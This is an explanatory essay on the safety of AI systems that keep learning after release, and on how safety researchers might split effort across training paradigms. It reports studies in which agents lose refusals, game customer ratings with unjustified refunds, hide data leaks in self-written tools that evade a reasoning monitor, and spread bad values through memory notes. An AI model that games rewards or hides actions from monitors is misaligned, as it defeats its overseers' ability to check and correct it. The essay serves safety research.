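AI developers usually train a model to behave safely, test it, and then release the version they tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the test results gradually go out of date. In *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, testingthewaters asks what it would mean to call a constantly updating model "safe" or "aligned" (pursuing what its developers and users want), and calls for methods that don't rely on a finished product. Current methods vary in how much they rely on one, and some have problems before any weights change.

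### Five methods and the changes that break them

Safety training before release adjusts the weights so that the model refuses, for example, to write malware. Developers assume that later changes will not undo this training. Weight updates during use can erode its effects, just as training on contract law can erode a model's knowledge of chemistry. Notes in an external memory can also weaken its effects, because the notes become part of the model's input. Safety training is still worth doing, because the LLM remains at the core of the agent and the training determines how the agent behaves at first.

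In evaluations before release, testers measure a model's dangerous abilities and observe its behavior in a sample of situations. The results apply to the weights, memory and harness they tested, so an agent can make them outdated even if it changes only its own notes. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) explains why testers can't easily test for this in advance. They can fill a memory with invented notes, but they can't reproduce months of use in which earlier notes influenced which notes the agent later wrote and kept. Developers can still reuse the test questions and grading methods on the changed system.

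Interpretability researchers look inside a network for whatever produces a behaviour, such as a direction in its hidden states that corresponds to honesty. Weight updates can change the network, unlike new notes. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the components behind refusals in Llama-3-8B, a small open model, during safety training, and found that these components changed gradually from one saved version to the next. Different sets of components could also account for refusals within the same version, so a developer who monitored only one set might miss something.

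Some findings still hold after a model is updated. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a larger Llama model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. They then shifted its hidden states along an honesty direction found in the original model, which lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The old direction still worked, but it didn't reverse the whole increase.

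Developers can also monitor the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. This works only if the reasoning reveals the harmful step, and an agent that writes its own tools can unintentionally hide that step in a tool. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on agents based on the model Kimi K2.5, some of which had learned from earlier tasks. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught around 90% of the harmful outputs when agents could edit their instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when they could edit their tools or skills. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request. Its reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked the details, so developers would need to inspect the tools too.

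A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually draws on several of these methods, so any lasting change to the system can undermine it. A developer could instead write a safety case for the update process, specifying what the system may change, which tests each change must pass and how quickly staff can reverse it. If a system designs its successor's training, the successor will need its own safety case, like any other new model.

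### How small risks add up

Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of removing a safeguard, such as the habit of refusing to reveal customer data. If the updates are independent, the chance of losing the safeguard within 1,000 updates is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A system would take about four years to reach 1,000 updates if it updated once per working day, but less than a day if it updated every minute.

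Real updates probably aren't independent, which can make the total risk lower or higher. Suppose a tenth of systems do work that carries a 1% risk per update, while the rest face no risk. The average is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of systems will lose the safeguard within 1,000 updates. If instead each update weakens the safeguard slightly, later updates become more dangerous. A per-update risk that rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over 1,000 updates gives a total of about 86%. Sharing updates also links the risks across copies, because a company that sends one bad update to a million copies will remove the safeguard from all of them at once.

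Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed both gradual and sudden declines in safety. They let 7-billion-parameter models train themselves on coding problems the models had invented, and found that safety, tested every 10 steps, fell fairly steadily over 200 steps. They also followed a simulated customer-service agent with frozen weights and a growing memory. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Each check used only ten test requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

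Re-testing can reduce the risk a lot. Suppose a developer holds back updates in batches of 100, tests the model with each batch applied, and discards the batch if the safeguard is gone. At the original 0.1% risk per update, each batch has a 9.5% chance of removing the safeguard. If the test catches 90% of such losses, the chance of releasing an unsafe version at any point in 1,000 updates falls from 63% to about 9%. If it catches only half, the chance is 39%.

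Testing also helps when updates take effect immediately. With a perfect test and a rollback every 100 updates, the safeguard would be missing about 5% of the time on average, compared with 37% over 1,000 updates without testing. But these calculations treat missed losses as random. If the test never includes a request for customer data, running it more often won't help.

### Agents that became less safe as they learned

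Nobody knows the real risk per update, but in several experiments safety declined sharply after little learning. In one, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with frozen weights work through programming tasks for three rounds and write down useful strategies. With those strategies in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Changing how an agent organised its work had a similar effect. Software spent 20 rounds improving an agent's procedure for coding tasks, and the final version produced three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the detail made that answer more harmful.

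Unusual or biased lessons might explain some of these results, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only harmless tasks to learn from in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They tested seven models with frozen weights as web agents and simulated household robots. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate of doing so rose from 37% to 51% on one set of web tasks.

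To test whether longer prompts explained the increase in harmful behavior, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, almost the same as before it had learned anything, so prompt length was not the cause. They concluded that the agents had learned from experience how to complete tasks, but not when to stop. After 800 steps, safety still had not returned to its original level.

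But part of the increase came from greater competence. In the household simulation, some agents had previously failed at harmful tasks because they wrote commands in the wrong format, and they learned the right one from experience. This made them more dangerous, but it didn't necessarily mean they had lost a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues gave learning the format as the main cause of 26.5% of GPT-4o's newly unsafe responses and 38.9% of Claude's.

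Das and colleagues compared learning agents with otherwise identical agents that hadn't learned. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the learning agents would fail. Across all the tests tried in the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). These figures also come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often a company's own agents would misbehave. On the 720 selected tests, learning also raised the share of tasks the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a company might still want agents that learn.

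### When narrow training has broad effects

A weight update can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training material. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's *Emergent Misalignment*, the original 2025 paper, reports that the model gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers added a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

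This matters for continual learning because a developer might check an update only on the task it was meant to teach. But the effect is less common than the original examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the misbehaviour rate was 20% on questions chosen because they produced interesting answers, and only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

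They also found that it tends to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its broader behaviour got measurably worse. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. A continual learner could also stop early, but it would need a way to tell when it had learned enough. If its job supplied similar examples every day for months, it could easily train for too long.

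The effect is also hard to measure reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. A developer who re-tests a model should therefore keep the test and the judge fixed, because otherwise a change in the score may have little to do with the model.

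### Herd's argument about memory

These experiments mostly measure whether a system still refuses or avoids harmful actions. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, is worried about a deeper change. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Companies will give AI agents lasting memory because it makes them much more useful. A person who knew a lot but couldn't form new memories would struggle in most office jobs.
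2. An agent with memory will store new beliefs as well as facts about its work.
3. Some of these beliefs will change what its existing goals mean in practice. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs. Its stated goal would stay the same, but it would act very differently.
4. Developers can't easily block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning.

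Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have cared about animals all along. Herd also thinks that an agent might reflect on its goals until they settle into a more consistent set, which could be better or worse than the original.

When Herd wrote this in April 2025, the evidence for changing values was mostly anecdotal, such as chatbots that claimed to be self-aware after long conversations. He said researchers could test the idea with existing memory systems. The experiments by Shao, Zhao and their colleagues support the claim that memory can change how safely an agent behaves. They provide much less support for the third step, because an agent that copies old procedures too readily hasn't necessarily formed a new view of what matters.

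Redwood Research adds that a rare bad value might spread through the notes an agent leaves for its future copies. An agent that wants long-term influence has a motive to persuade those copies to want the same thing, which agents without such a goal lack. Even if only one session in 10,000 produced such a note, later sessions might read it and write more. Redwood called this risk speculative in August 2025 and knew of no clear examples.

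One commenter on Herd's post thought that learning would make most current alignment work "fall apart". Herd expected the existing methods to remain useful but not to be enough, because developers would also have to deal with what the agent learned later.

### Catching and reversing bad changes

Developers can collect updates, test them in batches and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Redwood also suggests using the original model to watch for misbehavior, since in this scenario it was mostly well behaved at the start. It could monitor the learning agent without access to the agent's memories, so a persuasive note in them wouldn't affect it. But it might misunderstand an action that makes sense only in light of those memories.

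Logging every edit makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. Developers can run the edited and unedited systems on the same task and compare the results, much as Das and colleagues did. If the memory is ordinary text, staff can also read it, although an agent could hide a message in notes that look innocent. Comparing weights is less informative, because developers can't tell from a list of changed numbers what the model will do differently.

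Some methods might catch harmful weight updates earlier. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's hidden states before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a set of directions in the hidden states associated with misaligned behaviour. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. This method worked on a known problem, but a continual learner might go wrong in a way that nobody has identified yet.

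A system that learns can also learn from corrections. In the same post, testingthewaters suggests aligning a continual learner through interaction, somewhat as people raise children. The corrections researchers have tried so far have only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Additional safety training on a model that had trained itself raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Later learning can also overwrite a correction, as happened to some useful rules in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

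If these measures fail, a company can still limit what an agent can do. Redwood argues that precautions strong enough to contain an AI that worked against its developers from the start would also contain one that turned against them later. If so, companies could reuse much of the existing work on access limits and monitoring, as long as the agent can't change those precautions.

### When a changed model must be tested again

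As of August 2025, Redwood knew of no leading AI company whose safety policy addressed the spread of bad values through memory. Some policies did include rules for when to test an updated model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. A model that updated every working day would make about 125 updates in six months. If each update had a 0.1% risk of removing a safeguard, the model would have about a 12% chance of losing one before the next assessment.

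California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a change is substantial. The law doesn't set a schedule for repeating particular tests.

The EU's AI Act deals with continual learning more directly, but its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, don't apply yet. They will require a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment won't count as substantial. A provider could therefore get approval for a certain kind of learning in advance, but the Act doesn't say how many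 updates the system can make before it needs another test.

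## When to do safety research if the training method may change

Safety researchers have to choose projects without knowing what kind of AI will become AGI. Results about LLMs may be out of date by the time AGI arrives, and researchers who study a method nobody has invented yet may guess wrong about what it will be. Byrnes and several others have given conflicting advice on how to divide the effort, in large part because they expect different things to happen before AGI.

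### The competing advice

Byrnes wants people to work on the safety of brain-like AGI long before such a system can do anything impressive, because he expects little warning after that. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that researchers can start before the training method is known, because if it resembles the brain's, they can study brains now. He also wants them to have sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments for testing dangerous systems) ready by the time the method arrives.

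When someone objected that AI research has stalled before, for as long as 30 years, Byrnes complained that this was Pascal's wager in reverse. People were declining to prepare for a risk because of a slight chance that it isn't real, whereas the original wager has them prepare because of a slight chance that it is. This is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty before acting, but it is less useful to a researcher with one career who has to choose between two risks, either of which might be real.

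In *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, the blogger testingthewaters asked the safety community to move some of its resources from LLMs to continual learners, and suggested asking the companies that build them about their safety plans. The forecast behind this advice failed, but the advice is still relevant because companies now want LLMs to learn continually too.

John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on AI alignment, argues more generally that nearly every research field has or had a big central problem, and that work on smaller problems usually loses its value if the central one needs a new approach. He compares this to friends planning a drive to a hotel in Los Angeles before anyone has chosen the main road. Planning petrol stops along one road is wasted effort if the group takes another, but a parking space at the hotel is useful either way. Wentworth thinks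 it is extremely obvious that AI safety will go through such a change of approach before superintelligence.

Greenblatt doubts this will happen before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He says most of the work in medicine, education and computer chess goes into small improvements that combine well, although each field has had at least one change that invalidated a lot of earlier work.

Another reader asked Wentworth what the friends should do if they thought one road was 65% likely. Wentworth agreed that they could plan for that road, but the hard case is when nobody knows what the roads are.

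Greenblatt gave the same figure for LLMs in a comment on Byrnes's post, putting "maybe like 65%" on their being the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035. By AGI he meant AI that fully automates AI research. He hadn't thought the estimate through very carefully, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He guessed a 30% chance that scaling LLMs would produce superintelligence. Because the 65% assumes AGI before 2035, someone who expects AGI in the 2040s has more reason to expect a different method.

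### What LLM research is worth if the method changes

Suppose a unit of LLM-specific safety work is worth 1 if AGI turns out to be an LLM. Let q be the chance that a change of method comes first, and t the share of the work's value that survives the change. The expected value of a unit is

V = (1 − q) + qt

Greenblatt's estimate gives q = 0.35. If a fifth of the value survives, V is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72. Work that helps equally under any method is then better only if each unit is worth more than 0.72.

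| Chance of a change (q) | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The top and bottom rows use the most extreme values Greenblatt could imagine. If general work is only a fifth as productive as LLM-specific work, it is the worse choice in every cell of the table. It may well be that much less productive, because it can't use the details that often make a problem solvable. Readers of Wentworth's argument disagreed on this point, and some expected a much less general solution to be so much easier to find and use that it would usually be the better choice.

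Nobody seems to have measured t. The closest experiment is the one on a Llama model, where an honesty direction found before fine-tuning removed 40–49% of the increase in misaligned answers. Calculating t would also require knowing how much of that increase a new direction, found in the fine-tuned model, could remove. And a new training method would alter a network far more than fine-tuning does.

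Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, gives a reason to expect earlier safety research to have little value after a deep change in the training method. Safety researchers were then writing a great deal about how LLMs imitate the characters in their training text. Byrnes doubted that this topic would stay central for other kinds of AI. He expected older questions to matter more for some of them, such as whether agents with very different goals would all seek power as a means to those goals.

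Researchers' skills will probably carry over to a new training method better than their results will. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that a good way to learn to find hotels is to find one, even in a city the group won't visit. Similarly, someone who has spent three years catching deceptive behaviour in LLMs will probably be quicker to catch it in another kind of system, even if none of the old tools work.

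### Shallow changes, deep changes and crowding

Greenblatt's 65% includes systems that start as LLMs and then learn much more through reinforcement learning, so the other 35% is mainly about deeper changes. A shallow change, such as adding continual learning to an LLM, could happen within the 65%, and it would also cost existing work some of its value. Suppose the chance of no important change is 25%, the chance of a shallow one is 40%, and the chance of a deep one is 35%. If 70% of the value survives a shallow change and 20% survives a deep one, then

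V = 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.60

Apart from the 35%, these inputs are invented. They show that ignoring shallow changes makes LLM-specific work look safer than it is.

The main difficulty with a shallow change is likely to be lack of time. A company could add continual learning to a model it already sells and release it in the next version. Most safety results would still hold, but researchers might have only months to fix the rest. A deep change would ruin more of their work, but someone has to invent the method first. Greenblatt also expects weak versions to come before strong ones, and thinks the rapid climb in AI's abilities will take roughly six months to a few years, depending on when you start counting. In Byrnes's scenario, little of the work survives and researchers get almost no warning, though the change may be twenty years away.

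The formula also treats every outcome as equally dangerous, but Byrnes expects the new method to be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs are. If safety work mattered twice as much after a change, general work would need to be worth only about 0.59, instead of 0.72, to match LLM-specific work.

Crowding matters even more. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think of LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Suppose that 95 of every 100 researchers work on LLMs and five work on one particular new method, and that each doubling of a field adds the same amount of value. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to the field's importance divided by its size. If the new method has a 17.5% chance of producing AGI, half of Greenblatt's 35%, another researcher adds

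0.72 / 95 ≈ 0.008 on LLMs

0.175 / 5 = 0.035 on the new method

The next researcher would do over four times as much good on the new method, and the best split would be roughly 80 to 20. So Greenblatt could be right that LLMs are the most likely route, and testingthewaters could also be right that some people should move. But the calculation assumes that the sixth person can find something useful to do, which isn't obvious when nobody has invented the method.

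LLM-specific work also has benefits that the formula ignores. It makes today's products safer, whether or not they ever lead to AGI.

### Leaving the later work to AI

Another argument for concentrating on LLMs is that they could do much of the later safety research themselves. If the first AGI is an LLM that its developers can trust, it could work out how to make its successors safe, whatever method is used to train them. People would then need to solve the safety problem only for LLMs.

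Wentworth thinks this would produce "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. People need to understand a lot about what will come after the current method to recognise which results will survive the change. They also need an AI whose more powerful successors will stay aligned, which he considers the core of the problem they hoped to hand over.

Greenblatt replied that developers might not have to judge the alignment research directly. They could test the AI's judgement in other areas and hand the work over to it if its judgement was good enough. They could also deliberately stay with deep learning, even if another method worked better, so that existing safety tools still applied. He guessed that careful use of present methods could bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, and was open to a considerably lower figure. Wentworth accepted that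 someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would turn down a better method.

Byrnes has a further objection if the assistant is built with the new method. He expects that by the time such a system can make a real contribution to alignment research, it will find inventing superintelligence much easier. An unaligned system also has no reason to solve alignment properly if it can impress people with a wrong answer.

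He is happy to use LLMs for this research but expects them to help only modestly. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts suggest that LLMs could do more. But a computer can check a formal proof, and there is no comparable way to check an argument that a future system will be safe. LLMs will probably be most useful for building tests and running experiments, and least useful for the conceptual work Wentworth worries about.

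### Work that takes years in sequence

Adding people doesn't speed up research in which each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a safety problem needs six years of such work, and AGI arrives one year after the training method changes. Researchers would then have to do five years of the work before the change. If the change came at the end of 2029, roughly Alexander's 25th percentile for an advance the size of the transformer, they would have needed to start by the end of 2024.

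AI assistance could reduce this. If the change precedes AGI by w years, and AI makes research s times as fast during that period, the number of years needed beforehand is

6 − sw

or zero if the result is negative. With one year between the change and AGI, a doubling of speed leaves four years to do beforehand, and a fivefold speedup leaves one. If a single training run takes the new method from unimpressive to superintelligent, which Byrnes doesn't rule out, w is close to zero and the assistance comes too late.

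AI won't speed up every step equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, expects much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow experiments, and expects human decisions to lag behind both. It illustrates the problem with a Cuban missile crisis running ten times as fast, in which Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The order of the work therefore matters. If the last of the six years is spent getting governments and companies to adopt a test, even a fivefold research speedup that year doesn't help, because the research must be finished before the year begins.

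The essay draws a similar conclusion about preparing for AGI in general. Some problems will arrive before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to solve them, and some solutions are possible only in advance. For example, an agreement to share power after AGI has to be made beforehand, presumably because whoever is ahead will have less reason to sign it later.

A leading group could also gain time by keeping its algorithm secret and using its lead to run tests. Byrnes thinks this would realistically add months, not years.

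Researchers also can't rely on a visible slowdown in LLMs as a signal to switch. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regretted using the word "plateau" in the title. He notes that chess engines get better with every version but can still only play chess. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things without ever acquiring other abilities that AGI needs.

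### What can start before anyone knows the method

Starting safety research early helps only if the work still applies later. Six years of work based on a wrong guess about the training method would mostly be wasted. Several kinds of research depend on that guess less than they might seem to.

Access limits, sandboxes and outside monitoring restrict what a system can do, so developers can design many of them without knowing how it learns. Greenblatt says most of his own research makes few assumptions about the paradigm, except that people can train the AI and that progress is fairly gradual. Gradual progress matters because limits designed for a system slightly better than people may not contain one that is far better.

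Researchers can also study lasting changes in existing models. They could give an open model hundreds of weight updates, or give an agent months of notes, and find out which safety tests detect the damage. This work would help a great deal if continual learning is added to LLMs. Some of it would also help after a deeper change in the training method, since any system that learns on the job can drift away from the behavior its developers tested.

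Wentworth studies how learning systems come to represent abstract concepts. He wants a theory whose claims he can test on many kinds of existing systems and then extend to new ones with mathematical proofs. Success would be very valuable, because such proofs would still apply if another architecture replaced the transformer. But the work may produce nothing usable for a decade.

Byrnes's research depends less on AGI resembling the cortex than it may seem. He studies agents that learn a model of the world and use it to choose actions that bring reward. Developers could build such an agent with deep learning or with something more like a brain, and he thinks the difference matters little for safety. His work would lose most of its value only if AGI learned in an entirely different way.

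Developers of a supposedly general safety method can test its generality with fairly little effort by trying it on a standard transformer, a recurrent model such as HRM, and a network whose memory changes as it processes input. If the method works only on the transformer, they should count it as LLM-specific when they decide what to fund. Success on all three would be encouraging but not conclusive, since all three are deep learning systems.

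### Warnings can advertise a method

Anyone who warns that a particular method could soon lead to AGI also points developers toward that method. Byrnes withholds parts of his own case for this reason. In the 2023 post, he says he has ideas about what powerful AI requires and what LLMs lack, but that spreading them could make dangerous AI arrive slightly sooner if they're right. He sees no loss in keeping them private if they're wrong.

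His advice depends on the claim that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, and he withholds some of his reasons for believing this. Other researchers can't check those reasons, so they have to decide how far to trust him before they give up work on LLMs.

By contrast, testingthewaters named the approaches that seemed most promising and listed keywords for finding them. This probably added little publicity, since the papers were already public and HRM's developers had released their code. A warning is riskier if it explains how to combine published pieces that nobody has yet put together, or why a neglected method would work at a larger scale. A writer can usually omit those explanations and still say which safety tests would fail on a model that keeps learning.

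Byrnes asks AI researchers to stop publishing insights that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He points to SpaceX as a company that publishes much less than AI companies do. He doesn't expect publishing less to delay such AI by much, and he accepts that the benefit to safety sometimes outweighs the harm of publishing.

Byrnes also worries about campaigns that attack LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says people trying to replace LLMs already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness". If the public message is that LLMs are the danger, these researchers can agree and present their work as the safe alternative. He thinks most of them are sincere. Campaigners could avoid the problem by objecting to any AI that people can't control, whatever method produced it.

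### Would pacing AI development slow a new method?

In 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes thought a pause on the largest training runs would probably help if LLMs were the route to transformative AI and backfire if they weren't. He guessed that companies divide their effort between larger runs and better algorithms, so limiting one would push more effort into the other.

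Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that leading labs will turn to new paradigms once scaling stalls, and a legal limit on the size of training runs could have the same effect as a technical one. But some methods have an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer did, and a limit would make it harder for companies to see how good those methods are. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

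The main proposal from 2026 concerns the pace of automated AI development rather than the size of training runs. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a pause. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes it as a request for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories want governments involved because any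 lab that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

If the worry is a new method, "automated AI development" is a better target than large training runs. AI agents that search for new algorithms inside a big company would presumably count, even if each experiment was small. A few people testing their own ideas on rented chips would not, because their work is neither automated nor at the frontier. The letter doesn't settle such cases, and Fortune (2026) calls its language "slightly vague".

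How much this gap matters depends on how much computing power the first working version of a new method needs. If Greenblatt is right, someone will get it to work on a large cluster first, and inspectors who know what the big data centres are running could notice. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, and inspecting the big data centres would help only a little. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate researchers who publish small experiments that discussing the idea is a waste of time.

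Governments can also restrict a finished model based on its capabilities, however its developers trained it. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Such rules could cover a continual learner that a company wanted to sell. They would do little in Byrnes's scenario, because he expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing the method, before they have released anything.
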